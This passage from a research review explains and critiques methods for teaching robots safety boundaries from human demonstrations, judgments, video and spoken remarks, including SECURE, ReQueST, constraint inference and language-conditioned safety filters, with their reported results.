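If the shield can't find a safe action, it keeps searching, because it has no separate fallback such as braking. In two simulated tasks it always found enough safe actions, in 0.06 to 0.08 seconds on average. A robot that works near people would still need a fallback in case the search took too long.

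The coffee arm's boundary also ignores speed. Its state includes the positions of the robot's joints and the person's forearm, but not their speeds, and each command is a change in joint position. The prediction therefore treats the arm as able to stop at the end of any step. That may be reasonable for a slow arm, but a fast one would overrun the boundary. The participants couldn't have corrected this, because they gave their safety examples around a paused robot.

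### Results in simulation and with a knife

Yang and colleagues compared SECURE with two methods that learn only from demonstrations of the task. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy the demonstrator's action in each state. Adversarial imitation trains two networks against each other. One learns to distinguish the robot's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and the other, the policy, receives a reward when the first classifies its behaviour as the demonstrator's.

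The two simulated tasks were driving a car across an area where 16 other cars moved at random and pushing the block. On a real robot, the task was to cut tofu with a knife near a person's arm.

| Task | Measure | Behaviour cloning | Adversarial imitation | SECURE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving | Success | 17.9% | 46.8% | 49.2% |
| Driving | Dangerous | 65.7% | 75.4% | 4.2% |
| Pushing | Success | 22.7% | 52.9% | 96.6% |
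| Pushing | Dangerous | 72.3% | 31.3% | 0% |
| Cutting | Success | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Cutting | Dangerous | 100% | 100% | 0% |

SECURE greatly reduced danger in all three tasks without making the robot less successful. The simulated figures are averages over ten runs of 100 episodes each, and the cutting figures come from ten episodes per method.

An episode here can count as a success even if it was dangerous. Under adversarial imitation, the success and danger rates for driving add up to more than 100%, so at least 22% of episodes were both successful and dangerous. With SECURE's shield, the car avoided danger but failed to reach its target in at least 46% of driving episodes.

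The comparison is also somewhat unequal, because SECURE learned from 1,024 near-dangerous states in the driving task and 1,476 in the pushing task, while the other methods had none. The results show that such examples are very useful to a robot that has a shield, but not that SECURE makes better use of them than another method would. The examples also didn't come from end-users. A program picked out the driving states by their distance from other cars, and the researchers produced the pushing states by steering the arm from a keyboard and deliberately pushing the block too high, too fast or both.

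For the cutting task, the researchers taught the robot by moving its arm by hand (kinesthetic teaching). They recorded five cuts and replayed each twice, once with a person's arm out of the way and once with the arm in the knife's path. In the second replay, they paused the knife until the arm had moved. They then held the robot still at random points along these motions and moved a person's arm near the knife to record 450 near-dangerous states. A camera tracked the wrist and elbow, and the software put a cylinder around the forearm.

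Without SECURE, the knife reached the person's arm in all ten episodes. With it, the robot waited for the arm to move and then continued cutting. The 12.5% gain in task completion reported in the paper's abstract is a relative increase, from 80% to 90%, or one more successful episode out of ten. The drop from ten dangerous episodes to none is much more convincing, although ten episodes are too few to show how rare contact would be in regular use.

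### The coffee study

The coffee study, with twelve participants, was the only test with end-users. In the first session, each participant guided the robot's arm through the serving motion five times. The researchers replayed the motion and paused it at four points. At each pause, the participant moved their own arm around the robot to show safe and unsafe positions, and tilted the cup to show safe and unsafe angles.

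The session took less than an hour and produced about 2,500 safe and 2,500 near-dangerous states per person. That is too many to label one at a time in an hour, so the system presumably recorded states continuously as people moved, which makes demonstration an efficient way to collect examples.

In the second session, the participant reached for one of four books and turned to certain pages while the robot set down the coffee. The researchers tested four versions of the robot. Its policy came either from that participant's demonstrations or from everyone's pooled together, and so did its boundary. Each participant experienced three episodes with each version and rated every episode. The average ratings, with standard errors in brackets, were:

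| Policy | Boundary | Task (of 105) | Safety (of 42) | Perceived safety (of 42) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individual | Individual | 73.3 (5.35) | 31.3 (3.31) | 33.2 (2.92) |
| Individual | Pooled | 77.1 (4.61) | 33.3 (2.74) | 35.4 (2.14) |
| Pooled | Individual | 81.6 (5.68) | 35.4 (2.20) | 36.4 (1.83) |
| Pooled | Pooled | 73.6 (5.72) | 35.3 (2.48) | 35.8 (2.04) |

A personal boundary paired with a pooled policy got the highest ratings on all three measures, and a personal boundary paired with an individual policy got the lowest. None of the differences was statistically significant. Yang and colleagues suggest that a policy benefits from more demonstrations, while a boundary benefits from being personal.

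The safety ratings fit the first half of that suggestion better than the second. The average rating across the two boundaries was 35.4 with the pooled policy and 32.3 with individual ones. Across the two policies, it was 33.4 with a personal boundary and 34.3 with the pooled one. These ratings don't support the idea that people feel safer with a boundary of their own, but twelve participants are too few to rule it out.

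The comments are more favourable to it. Besides the participant who found the pooled boundary overly safe, another complained that with that boundary "it felt like the robot was aiming the coffee cup to my face". But every version had a boundary, so the study can't show how much safer people felt than they would have without one.

### How many examples, and how many mistakes?

End-users won't always have an hour to spare, and they will make mistakes. Yang and colleagues tested both problems in simulation. When they cut the driving examples to 1%, or about ten of each kind, collisions rose from 3.3% to 14.0%. They describe this as robust, and the rate is still far below the 72% without a shield, but the risk is about four times as high. In the pushing task, the toppling rate was 8.7% with 10% of the examples and 15.3% with 1%.

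Having too few dangerous examples can be worse than having few examples overall. The driving results hardly changed with one near-dangerous state for every two safe ones, but with one for every four, the network classified every state as safe and the collision rate jumped to 73.7%. In the pushing task, training still worked at one to four but not at one to ten. A person who shows a robot lots of good behaviour and only one or two hazards could end up with no boundary. Engineers can give each rare example more weight in training, or design the interface to prompt users for more dangerous examples.

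The most surprising claim is that SECURE performs well even when up to half of the labels are wrong. If someone flips the label of each state with a probability of 50%, a near-dangerous state is as likely to carry the label "safe" as a safe state is. The labels then contain no information about danger, and no method could learn a boundary from them. The supplement to the paper reports these results:

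| Labels flipped | Driving: success | Driving: collision | Pushing: success | Pushing: toppled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.3% | 3.3% | 99.3% | 0% |
| 10% | 44.0% | 8.3% | 77.6% | 17.0% |
| 25% | 48.3% | 4.0% | 32.0% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 42.7% | 5.3% | 64.7% | 3.0% |

These figures don't show general robustness. In the pushing task, success fell sharply and varied widely between runs (the standard deviation at 50% was 42 points). In both tasks the robot was most dangerous with the fewest wrong labels, which is hard to explain if more wrong labels mean less information.

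The supplement doesn't explain how the researchers chose which labels to flip. This is a guess, but if they mostly relabelled safe states as unsafe, the robot would have become too cautious, which would fit its few topples and few successes. Until somebody repeats the test with a stated procedure, it would be unwise to assume that a boundary stays reliable when many examples are mislabelled.

### Learning from attempts that failed

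SECURE assumes that everything in a task demonstration is safe and that people can show danger on request. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption fails in driving, where demonstrating an undesirable state could injure someone. The first assumption may fail with beginners. Someone learning to steer a robotic wheelchair, for example, is likely to bump into things and may not know exactly where each attempt went wrong.

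*Credit Assignment Safety Learning from Human Demonstrations* (Prabhakar and Billard, 2021) proposes a way to learn from demonstrations that include failures. The person labels each demonstration as a whole: safe, successful but uncomfortably close to danger, or failed. The algorithm then works out which part of a failed attempt caused the failure, a problem known as credit assignment.

The algorithm starts by treating every point of a failed attempt as unsafe. This is too strict, because an attempt that ends in a collision may have begun safely. So the algorithm gives each of these points a slack variable, the amount by which h at that point may exceed the value for failure. It penalizes slack and looks for a smooth function h that needs as little of it as possible.

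Suppose a failed attempt with a target of −0.5 and a successful attempt with a target of 1 start in the same place. The successful attempt requires h to be at least 1 there, so the failed one needs an allowance of at least 1.5. No successful attempt passes through the point of collision, so h can drop to −0.5 there without any allowance. The algorithm thus separates the harmless start from the collision without anyone labeling either point.

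Prabhakar and Billard tried this in a two-dimensional simulation with one round obstacle. The failed attempts stopped when they touched the obstacle, so none entered it. The learned function still marked the obstacle's area as unsafe, without any information about the number, position or shape of obstacles. It also rated a patch of open floor as less safe, because some failed attempts had crossed it and too few successful ones had.

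That patch shows the method's weakness, which is that the algorithm identifies places that only failed attempts visit, and these aren't necessarily the places that cause failure. If a wheelchair user takes an unusual route and later hits a door frame, the algorithm may treat the whole route as suspect. More successful demonstrations would correct this, but beginners find those hardest to provide.

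The simulation was also easier than a real wheelchair because the simulated robot could change its velocity instantly. A wheelchair needs time to brake, so the algorithm would have to trace a crash back to the moment when it became unavoidable. No people took part in the simulation, and scores based on the distance to the obstacle stood in for a user's verdicts. The wheelchair tests were still being planned.

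### Judging imagined behaviour

Some failures are too serious to happen even once. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, a method that lets people judge dangerous behaviour that has never taken place. The robot first learns a model of its surroundings that predicts what will happen after each action. It then uses the model to generate imaginary behaviour and asks a person to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral. It learns from these labels to predict how the person would judge new situations.

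If the robot generated this behaviour at random, the person would waste time on uninformative examples. ReQueST therefore searches for four kinds:

- behaviour that it can't classify confidently, measured by the disagreement between several networks
- behaviour that it predicts to be very good, which exposes cases where it is wrongly optimistic
- behaviour that it predicts to be very bad, which supplies the examples of danger that ordinary operation rarely produces
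- behaviour unlike anything the person has judged before

The person also sees what the robot has learned so far. If the robot presents driving into a wall as very good behaviour, it needs more training.

Reddy and colleagues tested the method on a simple navigation task with a trap in one corner. The robot started far from the trap in training and close to it in testing. ReQueST learned to classify every unsafe state correctly, and the robot never entered the trap. Methods that used labels only for states the robot had visited learned nothing about the trap, and 75% of their test runs failed. The researchers designed the task to produce this failure, so it shows what imagined examples can add. A program provided the labels, so the experiment does not show whether people can judge such examples.

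In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested the method with real people in a virtual world. An agent had to collect three apples in an arena without falling off the edge. Twenty paid contractors each spent eight hours exploring the arena, and the system learned from their recordings to predict the next video image after each action. One contractor then spent ten hours watching short videos generated by the system and drawing a curve for each that rated every moment from −1 (bad) to 1 (good). The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and went below zero near the edge.

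Depending on the size of the arena, the method led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary trial-and-error learning, in which the agent fell more than 900 times even in the best case. All the falls during ReQueST's training were the contractors' mistakes. When the researchers retrained the system without the recordings of those falls, the agent was about as safe as before. The agent could therefore learn about falling without the contractors having to fall, just as the participants in the coffee study didn't have to get burned.

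The agent was less capable, however, collecting two apples on average while the one trained by trial and error collected all three. Training it also took 170 hours of human work, though the agent stopped improving after roughly 250 of the 700 curves. Of those hours, 160 went into exploration for the predictive model. Other tasks in the same surroundings could reuse the model, but 160 hours is still far more than anyone would spend teaching a robot to serve coffee. Rahtz and colleagues describe the work as extremely monotonous, and some contractors got mild motion sickness.

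ReQueST also differs from a safety filter by combining the goal and the danger into a single score. Suppose a good state is worth 1, a neutral one 0 and an unsafe one −1. A state that is 60% likely to be good and 40% likely to be unsafe then scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the robot would prefer it to a neutral state with no risk. A larger penalty would change that, but a suitable size can be hard to find. When Rahtz and colleagues raised the penalty for a fall from 1 to 5 or 10 in the trial-and-error method, the agent failed to learn the task. A filter avoids this particular problem because it doesn't let the robot cross the boundary, however much progress that would make on the task.

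Like SECURE, the method works best when danger comes with some warning. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The cup is lost as soon as the gripper opens, so there is hardly any state between safety and danger for a person to show or judge. They suggest practising with plastic cups in the hope that the lesson carries over. A robot could also stick closely to the motions that people have shown to be safe, but that won't help if the hazard lies on the way to the goal.

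### Using the robot's own attempts as examples of danger

More recent research has tried to learn boundaries without requiring people to demonstrate danger. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) infers the constraint from experts' behaviour, and *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data* (2025) builds the barrier from demonstrations recorded in advance. *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) goes further by letting the robot generate the unsafe examples itself.

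Their method changes adversarial imitation, in which a network learns to tell the robot's behaviour from the demonstrator's, by giving that network the form of a control barrier function (CBF) condition. For a step from state s to state s′, the network computes h(s′) − h(s) + α(h(s)), where h is the barrier function. This score is high when h rises, or falls only slowly, and low when h falls fast. Training raises the score for the demonstrator's steps and lowers it for the robot's. It produces both a barrier function and a policy. The demonstrator only has to record states, such as positions, not the commands that produced them.

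The method treats everything the demonstrator does as safe and everything the robot does as unsafe. The second assumption is false, since a beginner robot does many harmless things. The method still works to some extent because a robot that keeps running into walls spends its time in states the demonstrator never visits. Training requires these collisions, and Vishwakarma and colleagues let them happen in simulation, with walls in random positions.

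They then tested small real cars on four obstacle layouts that weren't used in training, with five trials per layout. They added the barrier to two existing methods, one that trains a policy network and one that plans a few steps ahead.

| Method | Reached the goal | Collided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy network | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Policy network with barrier | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Planner | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
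| Planner with barrier | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

With the barrier, neither method caused collisions, but only the planner completed the task reliably enough to be useful. A car that avoids every obstacle but reaches the goal only once in 20 trials hasn't learned much about where it may drive. In simulation, the planner's task reward was higher without the barrier (0.455, against 0.338 with it), but it collided in 12.3% of runs.

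Vishwakarma and colleagues learned the barrier and the policy together. When Yang and colleagues did the same in their driving task, the car collided in 77.7% of episodes, compared with 3.3% when they trained the barrier first. The two studies used different tasks and training rules, so their results don't contradict each other, but they suggest joint training needs care.

The newer method spares users from demonstrating near-dangerous states, but it also removes their most direct way to tell the robot that 30 cm is too close. Vishwakarma and colleagues note that unsafe demonstrations could be added to the training data alongside the robot's own attempts, though they haven't tested this. They warn that the barrier can become too cautious when the demonstrations cover only a few of the acceptable ways to do a task. If someone always passes a table on the left, the robot may learn to treat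 the right side as dangerous.

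## What can a robot infer when people show only safe behaviour?

A person in a hurry who takes the long way round is probably avoiding something on the short way. Constraint inference uses such detours to work out where a boundary lies. Other routes are weaker evidence, because someone who always passes a table on the left may simply have had no reason to go right. With this method, people only have to do the task safely, without supplying the near-dangerous examples that SECURE needed, but the robot has to make assumptions about what they were trying to do.

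### From a detour to a forbidden square

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, assume that the robot is given the quantity the demonstrator wants to minimise, such as path length. It is also given the path's required start and end, and the motions that are physically possible. If the demonstrator chose the safe path with the lowest value of that quantity, any physically possible path between the same points with a lower value must break a rule the robot wasn't given, because otherwise the demonstrator would have taken it.

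Suppose a person guides the coffee arm across a desk divided into twelve squares. The cup moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right, and each move costs 1. A laptop is on square B, but the robot has no information about it.

| Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 | Top 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | A | B | Goal |
| Bottom 1 | Bottom 2 | Bottom 3 | Bottom 4 |

The person takes the cup from Start to Goal along the top row, which takes five moves. The only shorter route takes three moves and passes through A and B. The robot can conclude that the six squares on the person's route are safe and that at least one of A and B is forbidden, but it can't tell which.

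The person then moves the cup from Top 2 straight down through A to Bottom 2. So A is safe, and B must be the forbidden square. If the person had gone round A, the robot would have learned that A is forbidden, because the only shorter route crosses A and no other square. It could not have inferred whether B was safe.

Chou and colleagues express this reasoning as equations and inequalities. They give each square the value 1 if it is forbidden and 0 if it is safe. The values along a demonstrated path must add up to 0, and those along a more efficient path must add up to at least 1. The first demonstration gives A + B ≥ 1, and the second gives A = 0. A solver then looks for whole-number values that satisfy all these conditions.

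After the first demonstration, 48 maps of the desk fit the evidence. After the second, only eight do. All eight mark B as forbidden, and they differ only in the three bottom squares that the cup never visited. Chou and colleagues can guarantee that the squares they mark as unsafe are unsafe, provided their assumptions hold. The guarantee doesn't show that the undecided squares are safe, so a cautious robot should avoid those too.

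A real robot arm could take infinitely many paths that are more efficient than the demonstrated one, so the method samples them. It starts from the demonstrated path and picks a random way to deform it. It then finds how far it can deform the path in that way while keeping it physically possible and more efficient than the demonstration, picks a random point in that range, and repeats the process from the new path. Each sampled path adds an equation. The most useful paths cross only one undecided square, because that square must then be unsafe.

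The squares can represent combinations of speed and tilt, for example, instead of places, and the quantity to minimise can be time. If someone carries a full cup slowly when they could have finished sooner, the robot can infer that some faster combination was unacceptable.

### People who aren't efficient

These inferences depend on the demonstrator being efficient, though Chou and colleagues allow for some inefficiency. They assume that a demonstration's cost is at most a fraction δ higher than that of the best safe path. A path counts as unsafe only if its cost is below the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ. For the five-move detour and a δ of 0.5, the threshold is 5 / 1.5 = 3.3 moves, so the three-move route still counts as unsafe. With a δ of 0.7, the threshold drops to 2.9 moves, and the robot can no longer infer from the detour that the three-move route is unsafe.

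Small safety margins are even harder to detect. If a person moves a cup 1 m across a desk and swerves 10 cm at the halfway point, the path is only about 2% longer than a straight line. Few people can guide a robot arm with 2% precision. A 30 cm swerve adds 17%, which is easier to distinguish from an unsteady hand. A robot that infers constraints from path length will therefore probably miss the small distances that make people comfortable, unless the demonstrator is very precise.

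Habit causes a different error. Someone may use the top row of the desk because they always have, even when there is no laptop, and the robot then infers a forbidden square that doesn't exist. If the person later crosses both A and B, the equations have no solution, which reveals that an assumption was wrong. Until then, the robot can't detect the error.

The robot may also be wrong about the cost function. A person might take a longer path because it is smoother or keeps the cup in view. Chou and colleagues assume the cost function is known because it is otherwise unclear whether a motion avoided a danger or served the person's goal. If the robot treats a preference for smooth motion as a safety rule, it may apply that rule in tasks where the person would be happy to take the shorter route.

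### Failure set or unsafe set?

Even perfectly efficient demonstrations leave it ambiguous which states are failures. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, argue that constraint inference recovers the unsafe set, rather than the failure set as researchers have commonly assumed. For a driver avoiding trees, the failure set is the trees' positions. The unsafe set also includes every state from which the driver can no longer avoid a tree. Control theorists call the unsafe set a "backward reachable tube".

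The argument starts with two drivers who have the same car and the same goal. One is told to avoid hitting trees, and the other to avoid every state from which a crash is inevitable. The first driver must also avoid those states, because entering one would lead to a crash. Both drivers therefore have the same best routes, and no number of safe demonstrations can show which instruction a driver received.

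To show which set of forbidden states a learning algorithm picks, Qadri and colleagues analyse a method that compares the expert's behaviour with that of a simulated learner pursuing the same goal with no constraint. A classifier scores each state by the logarithm of the ratio of the learner's visit frequency to the expert's. A state that the learner visits twice as often as the expert scores log 2, or about 0.7. A state that the expert never visits scores infinity, and the method marks it as forbidden.

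The proof assumes that the expert's behaviour varies enough to reach every state outside the unsafe set. The forbidden states are then exactly the unsafe set. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that this coverage is hard to guarantee, though demonstrations of many different tasks help. Where coverage is incomplete, the classifier marks safe states as forbidden because no demonstration reached them. A person who stays farther from trees than necessary would also make the forbidden set larger than the theorem predicts.

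To test the theory, the researchers simulated two cars that had to drive around a circular obstacle. One could change its speed and direction more than twice as sharply as the other. The researchers collected about 200 demonstrations from trained policies that knew where the obstacle was. For both cars, the learned constraint resembled the true unsafe set, which the researchers had computed separately. The agile car's unsafe set was hardly larger than the obstacle, and Qadri and colleagues think the difference between unsafe set and obstacle had gone unnoticed because researchers often use agile robots.

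I think their result is mostly compatible with Chou and colleagues' claim that their method generalises across robots with different dynamics, although the two seem to conflict.

The demonstrations are consistent with either the failure set or the unsafe set being forbidden. Chou and colleagues' guarantee covers only squares that are forbidden under every possible explanation of the demonstrations. One such explanation is the failure set, which is the same for every robot, so those squares must lie inside it. The classifier treats everything the expert never visits as forbidden, so it learns the larger unsafe set, which depends on the robot.

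### Moving the boundary to another robot

The difference matters when somebody copies a learned boundary to a new machine. The original coffee arm brakes at 2 m/s² and needs 0.25 m to stop from 1 m/s. Suppose the robot has learned exactly that boundary from demonstrations and an engineer copies it to two other arms:

| Arm | Distance needed to stop from 1 m/s | Effect of the copied 0.25 m boundary |
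| --- | --- | --- |
| Brakes at 4 m/s² | 0.125 m | keeps the arm farther away than necessary |
| Brakes at 1 m/s² | 0.50 m | lets the arm get too close to stop |

At 0.30 m, the arm with weak brakes is on the permitted side of the boundary but can no longer avoid a collision. To prevent this, the engineer can treat the copied boundary as a new failure set and compute the states from which the new arm cannot avoid crossing it. Qadri and colleagues show that a robot that plans this way stays safe but may be more cautious than necessary. It may sometimes find no permitted way to do the task.

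Learning a constraint from an agile robot and transferring it to a slower one works better, because the agile robot's unsafe set is close to the failure set. Qadri and colleagues also suggest learning a constraint from each of several different robots and keeping only the states that all the constraints forbid, but they haven't tested this.

For a robot whose body stays the same, learning the unsafe set is an advantage because a safety filter needs that set. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* applies this idea, starting with a controller that pursues the goal and ignores safety. A network learns which states the expert was avoiding by comparing the controller's behaviour with the expert's. The network then labels new runs of the same controller as safe or unsafe, and those labels are used to train a control barrier function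 (CBF).

The researchers tested the filter on four simulated systems: a simple wheeled robot, a car, an inverted pendulum and a quadcopter. It outperformed two earlier methods, which treat states at or beyond the edge of the demonstrations as unsafe whether or not the expert had any reason to go there. It performed about as well as a CBF trained with correct labels. However, the demonstrations came from CBFs and controllers that the researchers designed, not from people, so the expert left the direct route only for safety. They note that if an expert makes unnecessary detours, the method learns to treat the skipped states as unsafe.

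### Asking for the right demonstration

On the desk, a trip from Top 2 to Bottom 2 resolved the robot's uncertainty, whereas a second trip from Start to Goal would have taught it nothing new. A robot that can choose where the next demonstration starts and ends may therefore need fewer demonstrations. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) presents a way to make that choice.

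Their method looks for points where a demonstration touches a boundary. At a bend in the path, the demonstrator could have shortened the path by cutting the corner slightly. If they wanted a short path, some limit must have prevented this. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions express this mathematically and give both a point on the boundary and the direction of the forbidden region. A straight stretch of path shows only that the stretch itself is safe.

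From these points, the method fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the boundary everywhere and how uncertain each estimate is. It then chooses the next demonstration in three steps:

1. It draws several plausible boundaries from the model.
2. On each one, it finds the point where the model is most uncertain.
3. It picks a start and a goal on either side of that point, so that the shortest safe path between them should press against the boundary there.

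The researchers compared this with choosing starts and goals at random. They tested how often each method correctly classified sampled states as safe or unsafe:

| Simulated robot | Chosen demonstrations | Random demonstrations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unicycle, first obstacle set | 99.96% | 97.88% |
| Unicycle, second obstacle set | 100% | 99.12% |
| Unicycle, third obstacle set | 99.56% | 94.92% |
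| Quadcopter | 99.19% | 94.23% |

For the quadcopter, choosing the demonstrations cut the error rate from 5.8% to 0.8%. On the unicycle tasks, most of the improvement was near the edges of obstacles. The method also made fewer errors with a seven-joint arm, in simulation and on hardware, but the researchers didn't report an accuracy figure for the arm.

These demonstrations came from a program that solved for the shortest safe path, so every bend was informative, whereas a person's path also bends when their hand wobbles. The robot's requests could also be awkward for a person, since the method sometimes accepts a starting point with only an estimated 30% chance of being safe. A person could refuse to start there, which would be useful information, but a solver can't refuse in that way.

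### Forty demonstrations from a keyboard

In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) trained their method, *SafeQIL*, on 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks, with a person steering from a keyboard. They treat these as expert demonstrations, which is reasonable because the demonstrators never incurred a safety cost. The study therefore doesn't show how the method would perform if the demonstrations included a beginner's mistakes.

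SafeQIL uses a network to estimate the probability that a state belongs with those in the demonstrations, rather than producing an explicit boundary. The robot receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.1 for a probability of 90% and 2.3 for 10%. The method also limits the estimated future reward from an unfamiliar state, based on a similar state that the person visited. This discourages the robot from entering unfamiliar states just because the reward there looks high.

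The researchers compared it with several other methods, including VICRL, which infers an explicit constraint. Each entry below gives the average reward (higher is better), then the average safety cost (lower is better).

| Task | Person | No constraint | SafeQIL | VICRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach a goal among hazards | 11.4 / 0 | 27.5 / 49.2 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 |
| Circle within boundaries | 24.3 / 0 | 58.8 / 392.2 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 26.3 / 5.5 |
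| Press buttons with a car | 14.1 / 0 | 19.5 / 299.3 | −3.8 / 70.1 | −14.1 / 34.7 |
| Push an object with a car | 7.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 245.4 | −0.6 / 57.2 | −9.1 / 55.8 |

SafeQIL reduced the safety cost in every task, by 30% to 92% compared with the unconstrained robot. But it never came close to the person's perfect record, and its total reward was negative in the two car tasks. VICRL was safer in three of the four tasks, though it did very badly at the two car tasks and failed to reduce the cost in the first. Neither method reliably learned to complete the task without breaking the rules, as the person had done.

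Papadopoulos and Vouros repeated two of the tasks with 80, 160 and 320 demonstrations. For nearly all the methods, more demonstrations generally worsened the balance between safety and reward. In the first task, SafeQIL's results with 320 demonstrations varied so much that its cost in a bad run (the mean plus one standard deviation) slightly exceeded the unconstrained robot's.

The researchers suspect that the demonstrator's strategy drifted over several days of recording, though they didn't test this directly. A person might pass the same obstacle on the left on Monday and on the right on Thursday, and an algorithm that looks for one consistent boundary has to reconcile the two. If this explanation is right, households where several people teach the robot would have the same problem from the first day.

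### Distances and angles from video

Doing a task in front of a camera would be easier for people than guiding a robot's arm or steering it from a keyboard. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning*, infer limits from video that records depth as well as colour. Their software, KCL, finds the objects in the first frame, picks a few points on each and follows those points through the video. It then uses the KKT conditions to find distance and angle limits that would explain the motion. For instance, if a mug's path bends around an obstacle and comes no closer than 30 cm, KCL can infer a 30 cm limit.

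The researchers first tested KCL on simulated demonstrations, with 1,000 planning trials per task. A car had to avoid an obstacle, and an arm had to carry a cup past one without tilting it more than 30°. They compared KCL with K-VIL, which imitates the movement of the points; ReKep, which has a vision-language model propose the constraints; and MBIRL, which learns a goal but no firm limits.

| Method | Car: avoided obstacle | Car: kept inferred distance | Arm: avoided obstacle | Arm: kept inferred limits |
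| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KCL | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| K-VIL | 99.7% | 18.4% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| ReKep | 60.8% | 0% | 97.7% | 64.9% |
| MBIRL | 7.0% | 0% | 2.1% | 0.3% |

The columns for inferred limits favour KCL, because it was the only method that planned with those limits. Even so, they show that K-VIL's car usually went closer to the obstacle than the demonstrator had, although it almost never collided. If the demonstrator had kept the larger distance for comfort, a collision count would have missed the problem.

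KCL can also work without a known cost. In the car task, the researchers gave it three candidate costs and had it estimate their weights together with the distance limit. It identified the true cost as dominant, and its error in the distance was 1.2 cm, compared with 1.1 cm when the cost was given. This is encouraging, but the candidates included the true cost, and in practice they might not include a person's reason for taking a longer path.

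In two tests, KCL learned from videos of people pouring from a mug and placing a hammer on a shelf. It divided each task into three stages and learned different limits for different stages, since a mug should stay upright on the way to the container but has to tip once it gets there. A robot arm then did each task five times from varied starting positions, keeping to the learned limits and reaching the goal every time. The errors in the learned distances were 2.0 cm for the mug and 0.4 cm for the hammer.

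Ten successful trials are a small sample, and they test whether KCL can learn from human video, not whether beginners can supply suitable video. The researchers also chose the kinds of limit that KCL could consider. It can learn that a mug should stay 30 cm from a particular laptop. A person could state a broader rule, such as "keep drinks away from anything electronic", in one sentence, but that rule isn't a distance between two tracked objects.

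## Can a sentence or a picture set a boundary?

A robot's safety filter can't directly use an instruction like "Keep drinks away from anything electronic." The system first has to identify the electronic objects, locate them and set a distance for "away". Models trained on large collections of images and text can now do part of this, so a person can try to set a boundary with a remark or a photograph while the robot is running.

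### From a remark to a region on the map

Santos, Li and colleagues built such a system for wheeled robots, which they describe in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*. Suppose somebody says "avoid the area surrounded by caution tape". The system responds in four steps:

1. A vision-language model, which relates words to images, draws a box around whatever matches the remark in the robot's current camera picture.
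2. The camera also measures depth, so the software can project the pixels in the box onto the floor.
3. The software adds that patch of floor to the failure set, alongside the walls and furniture.
4. It recomputes the unsafe set, and the safety filter starts using the new one.

The result resembles a hand-drawn no-go zone, except that the person doesn't draw the outline. The region can grow as the robot sees more of the area, because the model applies all the remarks so far to each new picture. But the update only adds to the failure set. The researchers don't describe a way to remove a region, for example after somebody has mopped up a spill.

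Reachability analysis is usually too slow to repeat while a robot is moving. But a remark tends to change only a small part of the map, so the software starts from its previous result. In one simulated test the update still took 3 seconds, long enough for a robot at the simulation's top speed of 1 m/s to travel 3 m.

Santos and colleagues first tested how much the wording matters. In a simulated living room, the robot had to stay off an exercise mat and some weights. When the command mentioned the "floormat and weights", the system marked 0.83 times the true area. With "exercise station" instead, it marked 4.04 times the true area, most of the room. For a rug in a hallway, four different wordings gave roughly the right area. The marked and true regions overlapped poorly in both homes, which the researchers attribute to a rule that ignores pixels far from the robot. They found that this did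 little harm, because the robot mostly needs information about what is nearby.

The robot then drove to a goal. It stayed off the mat and the rug when it had both the remark and the safety filter. With the remark alone, it collided with an obstacle in the living room and drove over the rug in the hallway. On a real robot, the full system went around an area of caution tape and reached the goal in 26 seconds, compared with 18 seconds for a robot that cut through the tape. These results are encouraging, but they come from a handful of scenes, each with a fixed start and goal.

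The remark also has to come early enough. When the researchers gave it 12 seconds into the drive, the robot could no longer avoid the mat, and the filter could only steer it off as fast as possible. Because a remark changes the safe set, a late one can leave the robot outside that set without the robot having moved, and the filter's guarantee then no longer holds.

### One filter for many sentences

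*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) avoids the recomputation by training a single filter in advance. A network takes the camera images, the sentence and a proposed action, and estimates how close the robot will come to breaking the rule. The same scene can therefore score well under one sentence and badly under another. If the score is too low, the filter samples other actions and picks the acceptable one closest to the original.

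The filter reduced violations in simulated picking, wiping and stacking tasks. It also worked to some extent for rules it hadn't seen in training, provided they were of the same general kinds, so a person can't easily tell whether a new sentence is close enough to the training rules.

Tabbara and colleagues found that adding the safety sentence to the instructions given to the model that controls the robot can have little effect on what the robot does. This is one reason they want a separate filter.

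### Rules about order

Some rules restrict the order of actions rather than describing a region, such as "Don't pick up the pie before putting the fish in the fridge". *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) enforces such rules with linear temporal logic, a notation for describing sequences of events with terms like "always", "eventually" and "until".

A language model translates the sentence into a formula, roughly "not holding the pie until the fish is in the fridge". Software then converts the formula into an automaton, a chart of the situations the robot can be in and the moves the rule allows between them. Before each action, a monitor uses the chart to check where the action would lead. If the robot plans to pick up the pie while the fish is still on the counter, the monitor blocks the action. A language model explains the violation to the robot's planner, which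 then proposes another action, such as putting the fish away first.

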